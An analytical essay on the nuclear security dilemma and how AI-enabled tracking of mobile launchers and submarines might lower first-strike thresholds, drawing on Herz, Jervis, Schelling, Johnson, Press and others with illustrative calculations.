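# What Makes an AI Arms Competition More or Less Dangerous Between Nuclear Powers: Regulators and Aggravators of the Security Dilemma

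## What a security dilemma is and when a nuclear crisis becomes unstable

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Scholars of international politics have used the concept since the 1950s to explain how states that don't want war can still end up in arms races and wars. It applies to artificial intelligence because a nuclear power might adopt AI for protection, to track an opponent's missiles or read a warning faster, and the opponent may see the same system as preparation for attack. A regulator is a condition that can make a security dilemma more or less severe. An aggravator is a condition, or a setting of a regulator, that makes the dilemma worse.

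### Fear without hostile intent

The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each worries that others may attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers power to protect itself from their power. That makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the process has no natural stopping point. Herz regarded the nuclear standoff of his day as the extreme case of a dilemma as old as human society.

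The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at about the same time, but he emphasized psychology. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) describes his view that people cannot grasp how their own peaceful motives could look threatening to someone else, so they never enter into the other side's "counter-fear". According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would overcome this mutual suspicion, and Herz disagreed.

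Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. He contrasted a household, which can put bars on its windows and alarm only burglars, with Britain before the First World War, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy of that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever the British intended. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists the usual triggers as building armaments, putting forces on alert and forming new alliances. Of these, an alert is the one a government can order in the middle of a crisis.

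Uncertainty about intentions drives the security dilemma, and Booth and Wheeler consider it unresolvable. The purpose of weapons is ambiguous, and no government can fully know what another is thinking, especially one that hides much of what it does. Their example is American missile defence. The administration of George W. Bush presented it as protection against limited attacks from states such as Iran and North Korea. Critics in potential target countries thought it could also support an American attack, because the United States might strike first and then intercept the few missiles fired in retaliation.

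A government in this position has to decide what its rival's build-up means, and then whether to respond with threats or reassurance. Misplaced suspicion creates hostility that neither side intended, while too much trust leaves the state open to coercion. Booth and Wheeler reserve the term "security dilemma" for this predicament and call the mutual loss of safety that can follow a "security paradox". Few writers keep the two separate. Herz's vicious circle and the Quincy Institute's definition both include the loss of safety in the dilemma itself.

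Political scientists have built a model of war around each of these mistakes. In the spiral model, both states mainly want safety. Each arms out of fear and takes the other's arms as evidence of hostility, so a threat meant to deter makes matters worse. In the deterrence model, one state wants more than safety and attacks when its opponent seems weak or lacking in resolve, so reassurance makes matters worse. Because a rival's arms build-up fits both models, the evidence rarely settles which one applies.

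Jervis gave examples of leaders who picked the wrong one. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection proved aggressive intent. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. Partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War, they treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited and legitimate grievances rather than as an aggressor.

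### Retaliation and the kinds of stability

In a nuclear security dilemma, a state's first priority is to protect its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The main threat to that capability is counterforce, which is attack on an opponent's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) expressed the relation as the number of missiles a state must expect to have left after an enemy's counter-missile strike to punish the attacker adequately. Because only surviving missiles can retaliate, a large arsenal at a few known sites can deter less than a small one that the enemy cannot find.

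A state can therefore benefit when its rival's nuclear weapons are better protected. Jervis recounts that in the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. Soviet leaders who were sure they could retaliate would have had less reason to fire early.

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first or fears that the other will. Arms-race stability exists when neither side in peacetime can gain much by building more weapons or fears falling behind if it does not. Jervis, who treated the relative ease of attack and defence as one of two main variables in the security dilemma, asked two questions about it. The first, whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, bears mostly on arms races. The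 second, whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow, given the forces both sides already have, bears on crises. One kind of stability can exist without the other. Two states might race for years while each keeps a force that the other cannot destroy, and two states that have frozen their arsenals by treaty might still leave their missiles exposed to a first strike.

Strategic stability is a looser term that usually covers both crisis stability and arms-race stability, though some writers use it to mean peaceful relations among nuclear powers in general.

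According to the stability-instability paradox, a measure that improves crisis stability can also make conventional war more likely. If both sides are confident that nuclear war will not come, each may feel freer to start smaller fights. Jervis saw this risk when he warned that a state that makes its rival less vulnerable also makes it safer for the rival to act against the state's interests.

### The first-strike threshold

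Crisis stability can be modeled as a leader's choice between striking now and waiting. Continued peace has a value of 0. The harm the leader expects from striking first is c, most of which comes from retaliation. The harm from being struck first is d, and p is the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will strike first.

| | Rival was not going to strike | Rival was going to strike |
|---|---|---|
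| Wait | 0 | d |
| Strike first | c | c |

Waiting costs d with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected harm is p × d. Striking costs c in either case. Striking first therefore looks better when p × d is greater than c, which is to say when

p > c/d.

The first-strike threshold, p\*, is the ratio c/d. If c is as large as d, the threshold is 1 and a strike is not justified, however great the fear.

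The chapter on surprise attack in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* gives a more general condition. It compares the odds that the rival will attack, p/(1 − p), with the loss from mistakenly attacking divided by the loss from mistakenly holding back. In the scoring used here, attacking a rival that would have stayed quiet brings a loss of c, and waiting for an attack that does come brings a loss d − c greater than striking would have. The condition becomes p/(1 − p) > c/(d − c), which rearranges to p > c/d. This simpler form assumes that striking brings a loss of c whatever the rival was about to do. If the rival has already begun to launch, a strike hits empty silos and the loss exceeds c, which raises the threshold.

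Suppose c = 90 and d = 100, because the missiles that survive a first strike would do nearly as much damage as the whole force. The threshold is 0.9, so a leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking. Now suppose that better tracking lets the state find most of the rival's mobile launchers, and c falls to 40. The threshold drops to 0.4. A fear of attack of p = 0.5, which was too low to justify striking first before, would now be enough, even though nobody's intentions have changed.

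Once an enemy can find the rival's launchers, being struck first would also do the rival more harm, since it may lose the means to retaliate or bargain. If its d rises from 100 to 150 while its c stays at 90 (again, invented figures), its own threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6, although its weapons have not changed. It also has a new reason to raise its estimate of p.

Nobody can measure c and d in a real crisis, so the numbers show only the direction of each effect. Jervis's account of 1914 offers a rough historical check. On land, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain an advantage that the other could not recover. At sea, everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications ruled out such a blow. The armies attacked, while the navies of the same governments, in the same weeks, prepared to defend themselves, as the threshold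 would predict. This is only one case, though, and it shows that leaders act on the c and d they believe in, even when they are wrong. Trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defender an overwhelming advantage on land.

### How one side's fear raises the other's

The estimate p changes because it depends on what the rival fears, and the rival fears what the first state may do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial fear grows as each side reacts to the other's fear. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

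Schelling found that the fear does not grow between two players who calculate rationally. He gave each player a known chance of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, error or a hidden preference for war. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each player's chance is 0.2, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back and the chance of attack does not rise. If each player's chance is 0.8, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack for certain. When the two chances are equal, the tipping point with these payoffs is 0.5. Reasoning about what the other player thinks does not raise the chance of attack below that point, and is not needed to make both attack above it. One unreliable player is also enough to make both attack. If one player's chance is 0.8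 and the other's is 0.2, the steadier player attacks in self-defence, and the less steady one foresees this and attacks too.

Fear compounds when it makes shooting more likely without anyone deciding to shoot. A nervous householder facing a burglar, for example, is more likely to fire by accident. The burglar sees the nervousness and becomes nervous himself, which frightens the householder further.

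Even rational governments can make each other more likely to launch by mistake. A warning system can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. For the same spending, a government that requires less evidence before it responds will miss fewer real attacks but act on more false alarms. If it comes to think an attack is more likely, it has good reason to require less evidence. That raises the chance that it will launch by mistake, and a rival that notices usually has reason to require less evidence too. Schelling showed that this process may level off or keep escalating, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other.

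In another invented example, each side's chance of striking equals 0.02 plus a fraction k of the other side's chance. The two chances then settle at 0.02/(1 − k), which is 0.04 when k = 0.5 and 0.5 when k = 0.96. If k is 1 or more, the chances keep climbing until one side crosses its threshold. A chance of 0.5 is below a threshold of 0.9 but above one of 0.4. So where thresholds are high, overly sensitive warning rules add to the risk of an accident, but where tracking has already lowered the thresholds, the same rules can lead a calculating leader to attack deliberately.

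Both sides would be safer if both made their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling found that in the fully symmetrical case, if neither side values a surprise victory above peace, they would do best to agree on having no warning system at all. He noted that such an agreement is hard to keep because neither side can observe how much evidence the other will demand in an emergency. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve the other's alert system, but added that some technical improvements in warning could give both sides more false alarms.

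Leaders can also directly influence each other's estimates of the risk of attack. When Khrushchev indicated he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba, he assured Kennedy that the Soviet leadership understood perfectly well that it could not attack the United States successfully. Jervis reads this as an attempt to remove any reason for an American pre-emptive strike.

### What the threshold leaves out

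A leader in a crisis can also back down. Jervis described this choice with the game of Chicken, in which a complete breakdown is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who expects the other to stand firm does best to give way. Suppose conceding means a loss of 10 and ends the danger, with d = 100 and c = 40 as before. Conceding is then better than waiting once p passes 0.1 and better than striking at every value of p, so neither side strikes first. The threshold for striking first matters when backing down looks worse than c, or when a leader believes that one concession will only bring the next demand, as the deterrence model implies. Chicken is also dangerous because each side gains by convincing the other that it will never yield, and both may succeed.

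The estimates of p and c can be wrong. Booth and Wheeler describe a habit among security planners of never relying on the best case, because misplaced trust could end in defeat or occupation. Planners who assume the worst will tend to overestimate p, while officers who overrate their own counterforce will underestimate c. Either error pushes towards striking first, and a crisis leaves little time to catch it.

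The threshold also applies only to attacks that somebody chooses. The baseline chances in Schelling's model include irrational acts and mistaken launches, either of which could start a nuclear war even when p is far below c/d.

Finally, scoring peace at 0 assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. A state that expects its rival to be much stronger in a few years may disagree. Jervis quotes Bismarck on both sides. Bismarck once called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government which regarded war as inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment.

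## The classification of regulators and aggravators

Jervis concluded that some conditions must soften the security dilemma, because war would be far more common if every state's efforts to protect itself frightened its rivals equally. He set out to list these conditions, and later writers have extended or disputed his list.

Jervis began with vulnerability. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, while a state that one blow could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would by then have been in grave danger, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. He also listed how much security leaders demand, how many enemies they expect to face at once, and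 whether inspectors can check what the other side is doing. None of these factors determines whether one state's gain in safety has to be another's loss, so Jervis added two more variables.

### Two variables and four worlds

The first variable is the offence-defence balance, which is whether it is easier to attack or to defend. When defence has the advantage, a build-up adds more to the builder's security than it takes from the rival's. The rival can then restore its position with a smaller build-up, and each later response shrinks in turn. Suppose one side adds 100 missiles and every response is half the size of the build-up that provoked it. The additions run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 200. If every response were instead as large as the build-up before it, the total would grow without limit.

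The second variable is distinguishability, which is whether a rival can tell a defensive capability or posture from an offensive one. When states can tell the difference, peaceful ones can recognize each other, an aggressor gives warning by acquiring offensive weapons, and governments can agree to ban those weapons. Jervis thought distinguishability comes close to abolishing the security dilemma, whereas a defensive advantage only eases it.

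Nuclear weapons change what counts as defence. Because a nuclear power relies on retaliation for its safety, whatever protects its second-strike capability is defensive, and whatever threatens its rival's is offensive. A shield over a state's own cities is therefore offensive too because, as critics of American missile defence argued, it could weaken the rival's ability to retaliate. By this standard, missile submarines were defensive in 1978, since their missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and hunting the other side's submarines required different equipment. Land-based missiles could serve defensive or offensive purposes.

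Together the two variables produce four worlds, and Jervis described a nuclear version of each.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | World 1, doubly dangerous: both sides rely on exposed missiles aimed at each other's missiles | World 2, a milder dilemma: both rely on land-based missiles, and destroying one takes more than one attacking missile |
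| **Postures look different** | World 3, no security dilemma but aggression is possible: both rely on submarines, and both can hunt them | World 4, doubly stable: both rely on submarines that neither can find |

New technology can move two rivals from one world to another. In the 1970s, Jervis warned that if both sides came to rely on land-based MIRVs, they could recreate World 1. A MIRV is a missile with several warheads that can each hit a separate target, so one missile might destroy several of the enemy's. By the same reasoning, an AI system that made submarines easy to find would turn World 4 into World 3. Jervis considered World 3 unlikely. He also thought it would be hard to keep stable, because a state that knows it would never attack tends to assume that its rival won't feel threatened when it hunts for the rival's submarines.

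Beliefs can also move rivals from one world to another. If leaders come to think they could fight a limited nuclear war by firing a few missiles at selected targets, submarines no longer look purely defensive, and World 4 becomes more like World 2.

The historical evidence for the scheme is mixed. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came closest to World 1, the most dangerous world, though he conceded that his theory could not easily explain how the same powers had got through several earlier crises without war. He also wrote that the technology of those years would have supported World 4, the safest, if leaders had understood it. How the period is classified therefore depends on whether one goes by leaders' beliefs or by their weapons.

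### Beliefs and motives

The political scientist Van Evera tested the theory on three historical cases. He found that the offence-defence balance markedly affected the risk of war, and that leaders' perceptions of the balance affected it even more. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but they support the same conclusion as the events of 1914.

Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) added information about motives. A new weapon changes what its owner can do, and it may also change what a rival thinks the owner wants. A rival with good reason to think the owner only wants safety can treat the weapon as a precaution, while a rival that doubts this may take it as evidence of hostility and raise its estimate of p. Two pairs of states with identical arsenals can therefore face dilemmas of very different severity.

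In a 2009 article on the concept of the security dilemma, Shiping Tang separated material regulators, such as geography and military technology, from psychological ones, such as fear and misperception. The distinction matters in practice because moving missiles into stronger silos limits what an attack could achieve whatever the rival believes, while a hotline helps only if it changes somebody's mind.

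*The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (Tang, 2010) also distinguishes motives, which are preferences about goals, from intentions, which are preferences about how to reach them. Two states might both want security, but only one might be ready to threaten its neighbours to get it. Tang regards that state as malign and thinks a security dilemma exists only between states that are not malign. On this view, the early Cold War was a spiral of hostility but not a security dilemma, because Stalin's Soviet Union was malign.

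This seems to make motives hard to classify, because if one side is malign, Tang's dilemma does not exist and there is nothing to regulate. Glaser's variable avoids the problem because it concerns what a rival knows or believes about a state's motives, which can ease or worsen a dilemma between two peaceful states. For the danger of a nuclear first strike, the difference is mostly in terminology, since a leader who fears attack faces the same choice whether or not the fear is correct.

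A more serious disagreement is over whether a meaningful offence-defence balance exists at all. Tang dismisses it as a "theoretical hoax". Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict*, discusses this question and also sets out offensive realists' objection to distinguishability. Offensive realists hold that states seek power whenever they safely can, and they see little hope of reading a state's intentions from its forces because aggressors have strong incentives to mislead.

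The first objection carries less weight for nuclear powers. It is very hard to say whether attack or defence has the advantage in war generally, because so much depends on terrain, skill and morale. How many warheads would survive a first strike is a narrower question with a definite answer, though governments may get it wrong. The second objection applies fully to nuclear powers, particularly where the capability is software that outsiders cannot see.

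### Johnson's claim about AI

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies, applied these ideas to AI in *AI and the Bomb* (2023), where Table 4.1 is titled "Security dilemma regulators and aggravators". According to Stratheia's *Book Review AI and the Bomb*, the chapter on the security dilemma covers the effects of dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), the psychology of the rivals, the quirks of individual leaders, whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy, and how AI might change the offence-defence balance. Johnson therefore follows both Jervis and Tang, and adds domestic politics.

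Overall, he claims that AI is "a dilemma aggravator primus inter pares", or first among equals. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, reports three reasons for this: AI breakthroughs could come suddenly, civilian systems can have latent military capabilities, and private firms outside state control drive much of AI's development.

These are good reasons to expect governments to race and to misread each other, but they bear mainly on arms-race stability and the fear of attack. None directly shows that AI would lower the first-strike threshold. Johnson argues separately that AI could lower it by helping conventional weapons get through air defences and by improving the tracking and targeting of nuclear missiles. Calling AI the worst aggravator also requires comparing it with other technologies. MIRVs threatened second-strike capabilities in a direct and calculable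 way, and it is not obvious that sudden breakthroughs or unruly firms make AI worse.

Arms Control Today notes that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyber and space systems, GPS and 3D printing. He also accepts, according to Stratheia, that shorter decision times, faster warfare and the mixing of nuclear with conventional forces result from technological change in general, and he describes AI as a product of that change rather than its origin. The claim is more plausible for the whole group of technologies than for machine learning alone.

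Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. He presents this as a tentative judgement because military AI is still new, but the mechanism makes sense. A government has a strong reason to let AI speed up its decisions if it expects to lose its missiles within minutes, but little reason if it is sure it can retaliate later. If Horowitz is right, AI will do the most harm in rivalries that are already unstable, and protecting missiles may reduce the danger more than restricting AI would.

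### Is an aggravator a separate kind of thing?

The offence-defence balance eases the security dilemma when it favours the defence and worsens it when it favours the offence, so the same condition can be a regulator or an aggravator. Most of the other conditions work the same way. A few, such as automation bias, add danger when present but do not ease the dilemma when absent. Automation bias still varies by degree, and officers can reduce it, so a separate category for it would add little.

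An aggravator also differs from a cause. Tang criticized the political scientist Stuart Kaufman for writing as if various conditions create a security dilemma, when "aggravate" or "exacerbate" would usually be the right verb. He regards anarchy, the absence of an authority above states, as a necessary condition for the dilemma but not its direct cause. The nuclear powers feared each other long before AI arrived, so AI can at most have made their dilemma worse.

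AI is better understood as a technology that changes several regulators at once than as a regulator itself, because it can make crises either safer or more dangerous depending on how it is used. One AI system might help a state hide its missile launchers, while another might help its rival find them. Johnson's claim amounts to a prediction that most of the changes will be for the worse, which can only be checked one regulator at a time.

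Transparency, meaning information that a state discloses or lets others observe, is hard to classify as a regulator or an aggravator because it can either calm a rival or alarm it. In the 1950s, both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles. Jervis argued that the decade would have been more hazardous if leaders had recognized this danger, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

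The first-strike threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose a leader with a threshold of 0.9 puts the chance of attack at p = 0.3, and so waits. Then the leader learns that most of the rival's bombers stand unprotected on a few airfields, and the threshold drops to 0.4. The rival realizes that the leader knows this and has more reason to use its bombers before it loses them, which might raise the leader's estimate of p to 0.5. Striking first now looks better than waiting, only because both sides are better informed.

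Other disclosures would have the opposite effect. If the leader learned instead that most of the rival's warheads were on submarines that nobody could find, the threshold would stay at 0.9. The rival would have little need to fire early, so p might fall to 0.1. (All of these figures are invented.)

The effect of transparency also depends on timing. Jervis says that American and Soviet leaders replaced their vulnerable bombers and missiles partly because they understood how exposed those weapons were. Knowledge that might have led to war in the middle of a crisis made later crises safer, because governments had years to act on it. Judging whether a government is transparent enough therefore requires asking what it reveals and when.

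### Three routes to a nuclear strike

A condition can make a nuclear strike more likely in three ways. It can lower the first-strike threshold, so that less fear is enough to justify an attack. It can raise the fear itself, the estimate p. It can also raise the chance of a launch caused by a false alarm, a malfunction or an unauthorized act rather than by a leader's comparison of p with c/d. Johnson (2022), in the War on the Rocks article *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, emphasizes the third most. He expects new vulnerabilities in nuclear systems to produce more mechanical failures, human errors, false alarms and unauthorized launches.

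One measure can reduce the danger by one route and increase it by another. Let s be the chance that a crisis ends in a deliberate first strike and e the chance that it ends in a launch by error. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − e).

If the chance of deliberate nuclear war (s) is 1 per cent and the chance of nuclear war by mistake (e) is 2 per cent, the total chance is just under 3 per cent. If both sides then install AI warning systems that give their mobile missiles more time to scatter, a first strike would destroy fewer missiles. The threshold for launching one rises, and s falls to 0.5 per cent. But the systems also produce more false alarms, which raise e to 3 per cent. The total is now about 3.5 per cent, so nuclear war has become more likely even though deliberate war is half as likely.

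In practice the routes interact. A false alarm that doesn't cause a launch can still frighten a leader and raise p. Inadvertent escalation also works through fear. A state might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft without knowing that the radar also warns of nuclear attack, and the rival might conclude that a first strike is coming.

The table below uses Johnson's two terms, but its rows synthesize the wider literature. For each factor, it gives the setting that aggravates the dilemma, the main mechanism, and how far governments can change the factor.

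| Factor | Aggravating setting | Main route | What governments can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence-defence balance | Attackers can find and destroy nuclear forces | Threshold | How well they protect their own forces; not what a rival learns to detect |
| Distinguishability | Defensive and offensive systems look alike | Fear | Some choices of weapon and posture |
| Speed of deployment | States field AI before they have proved it | Error, then fear | Their own pace, at the risk of falling behind |
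| Decision time | Leaders have minutes to judge a warning | Error and fear | Alert levels and launch rules; not missile flight times |
| Human judgement | Officers accept a machine's output without checking it | Error | Training, procedures and who holds authority |
| Transparency | Disclosures reveal weakness or hostile preparations, or silence leaves rivals to guess | Fear, and sometimes the threshold | What they disclose, and when |
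| Verification | Nobody can check whether a rival keeps a limit | Fear | Very little without the rival's agreement |
| Motives | A rival wants more than safety, or others believe it does | Fear | Their own aims and signals; not the rival's aims |
| Number of rivals and private actors | Many states and firms can affect a crisis | Fear and error | Alliances and rules for firms; not who already has nuclear weapons |

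Only the offence-defence balance acts mainly on the threshold. The other factors act mostly through fear and error, so they matter most where the threshold is already low. This is why Horowitz's condition, confidence in a second strike, affects nearly every other factor in the table.

### What governments can change

Van Evera traces the offence-defence balance to technology, doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomatic arrangements. Governments can choose their doctrine and diplomacy fairly freely but can hardly change their geography. They can sometimes, however, agree to limits that make attack harder, as greater distance would. In the 1920s the United States could not defend the Philippines without also being able to threaten Japan's home islands. At the Washington Naval Conference, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not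 to fortify its Pacific islands. As Jervis explains, the Japanese fleet was then too small to defeat the American one far from Japan, while an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without protected bases to attack Japan.

The bargain could last only while both sides were content with what they had. When Japan set out in 1941 to take Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, American bases in the Philippines became a threat to its shipping, and the dilemma could no longer be solved. An agreement can change the balance for years without affecting either side's motives, but it can fail if those motives later change.

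A government can act on several factors in the table without an agreement with its rival. It can hide or harden its own missiles, keep an untested AI system away from its warning network, or require an officer to check a machine's alert against a second source. Each of these steps can make its forces less likely to launch by mistake or less tempting to attack, and the rival may benefit even if it does nothing in return. But the government may give up speed or military advantage while its rival does not, which makes such steps harder to sustain when they limit the use of AI than when they protect missiles.

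## Offence, defence and the survival of nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence reverses the usual meaning of defence, because states protect themselves by being able to retaliate. Even a missile too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city counts as defensive, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. Between nuclear powers, the offence-defence balance therefore depends on whether it is easier to find and destroy nuclear forces or to hide and protect them.

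Greater accuracy can turn a retaliatory weapon into a counterforce weapon, as happened to the submarine missiles that Jervis counted as defensive in 1978. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. The submarines that guarantee American retaliation could now also take part in a first strike, and Russian and Chinese planners have to allow for that.

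Land-based missiles have improved too. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, estimates that two American Minuteman III warheads aimed at one Russian silo had roughly a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance now. An attacker was once limited to two warheads per silo, because a warhead that missed could explode close enough to destroy the next one. Now that misses are rare, an attacker can send a third. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, a 96 per cent chance for two implies an 80 per cent chance for one. Against a rival with 200 silos, two warheads per silo would then leave 8 silos intact on average, and three would leave 1 or 2.

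More accurate warheads also need less explosive power. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's yield, so a warhead that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield. Press adds that accurate warheads can destroy silos by exploding in the air, which produces little or no fallout. A leader may find a first strike less objectionable if it kills fewer civilians, which would lower c and the first-strike threshold.

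Silos don't move, so better missile guidance made them vulnerable even without AI. AI matters mainly for the forces that survive by hiding, namely truck-mounted missile launchers and missile submarines at sea.

### The argument that AI favours a first strike

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. With AI added, the argument has five premises:

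1. Sensors can detect mobile launchers and submarines across most of the area where they operate.
2. AI can pick them out of the data fast enough to keep track of them.
3. Weapons can reach them before they move away.
4. The attack destroys so many that the survivors, perhaps thinned further by missile defences, cannot punish the attacker adequately.
5. The rival believes all this.

A disarming strike works only if the first four premises all hold. The fifth can do harm by itself, because a government that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable has the same reasons to fire early as one whose missiles are vulnerable.

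In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. To show how much had changed since then, Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover, and concluded that the country's launchers had become vulnerable to detection and attack. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, found the analysis impressive but thought it could give an exaggerated picture. Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area and Russia about 140 times, so aircraft watching from outside their borders would miss most of the interior.

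### Detecting launchers

*Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) gives the best public assessment of what satellites can do. Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get over land about 30 per cent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran used weather records for 2021 to check two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. An attacker who has to locate every target at the same moment could not rely on such satellites.

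Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a fleet of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. The fleet would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and a similar sum to operate for 20 years. It would have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

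Radar satellites have become far cheaper since the 2007 study. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. But these cover roughly one-hundredth as much ground per orbit as the large satellites in the study, so replacing one large satellite would take about 100 small ones, at a total of $0.5 billion to $1 billion. By this rough measure, it has become affordable to look often at a few chosen places, but the cost of watching a whole country has fallen much less. Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface.

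Drones could fill some of the gaps. Horowitz describes how they might follow launchers continuously while algorithms combine the drones' data with other intelligence. But drones could not fly over Russia or China in peacetime and would face air defences there in war.

Some writers claim that the problem of tracking launchers is already close to solved. *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets*, published by the security news site The Cipher Brief, describes radar and optical satellites combined with AI as capable of constant, almost real-time surveillance of the globe. This claim comes from the trade press and does not show how many launchers anyone has followed or for how long. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that there was still no empirical evidence to decide between the optimists and the pessimists on AI and strategic stability. Intelligence agencies may know more, but they have strong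 reasons to keep it secret.

### Detecting submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because radar and light barely penetrate seawater. Some analysts have suggested that radar satellites could detect the waves a submarine makes at the surface. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 0.1 to 0.2 metres, which a satellite might detect only if it were already pointed at the right spot. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would produce no detectable surface waves.

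A more plausible method is to place sensors where submarines have to pass, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and to use AI to pick out the submarines' sounds from background noise. The US Office of Naval Research set up Task Force Ocean to build datasets about the sea and train algorithms that track better than people do. Horowitz doubts that this will make the oceans transparent. Underwater drones are small, have little power and can't easily send data through water, so they would have difficulty following a submarine in real time. Tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI.

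Press replies that critics tend to test one new sensor at a time, while navies hunt with many. During the Cold War the United States learned the routes and habits of Soviet submarines in peacetime, concentrated its sensors at strategic points, and practised following the submarines on patrol. In some periods it trailed all of them. A submarine force can therefore be far less safe than it looks, though this history doesn't show how safe submarines are today. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data for this part of their case.

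Submarines also carry a risk that mobile launchers share only in part. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a technical breakthrough could make a country's safest nuclear force its most exposed without the country knowing. A country that relies on a handful of submarines could lose its second-strike capability this way.

### Recognizing targets and deceiving the searcher

The second premise depends on AI because satellites, drones and seabed sensors produce far more data than analysts can examine. Press argues that machine learning excels at finding faint patterns in noise and will improve as it trains on more recordings of submarines and launchers.

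Because launchers are rare, even an accurate algorithm can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 300,000 similar trucks, and an algorithm classifies 99 per cent of both correctly. It would flag 99 launchers and about 3,000 ordinary trucks, so only about 1 in 31 alerts would be real. A second sensor or a record of where each truck came from could reduce the false alerts, but only if it did not make the same mistakes.

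The rival would also try to cause mistakes. Edward Geist, in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI can strengthen deception as well as detection, so it need not reduce uncertainty in war and could even increase it. Fetter and Sankaran note that in the 1980s the Soviet Union had a programme to build a mobile nuclear missile inside a vehicle that looked like a common articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other such lorries on Soviet roads. Today, they add, a state could use generative AI to imitate the radio traffic of its launchers, with hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one.

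A state may also save its best deceptions for wartime. The attacker's algorithms will then have been trained on peacetime behaviour, and the attacker cannot find out how well they work against the full set of decoys until the attack begins. A disarming nuclear strike has to work the first time, so the attacker cannot learn from its errors as armies can in a long conventional war.

This seems to me the strongest objection to the second premise, because deception does not have to fool the attacker every time.

 

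The attacker must destroy nearly all of its targets, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive an attack. Press observes, however, that even sceptics of AI concede that the operators of nuclear forces will be less confident that those forces would survive. A state cannot easily test whether its decoys fool a rival's secret algorithm. Deception may therefore discourage the attacker without reassuring the defender, whose fear also contributes to the security dilemma.

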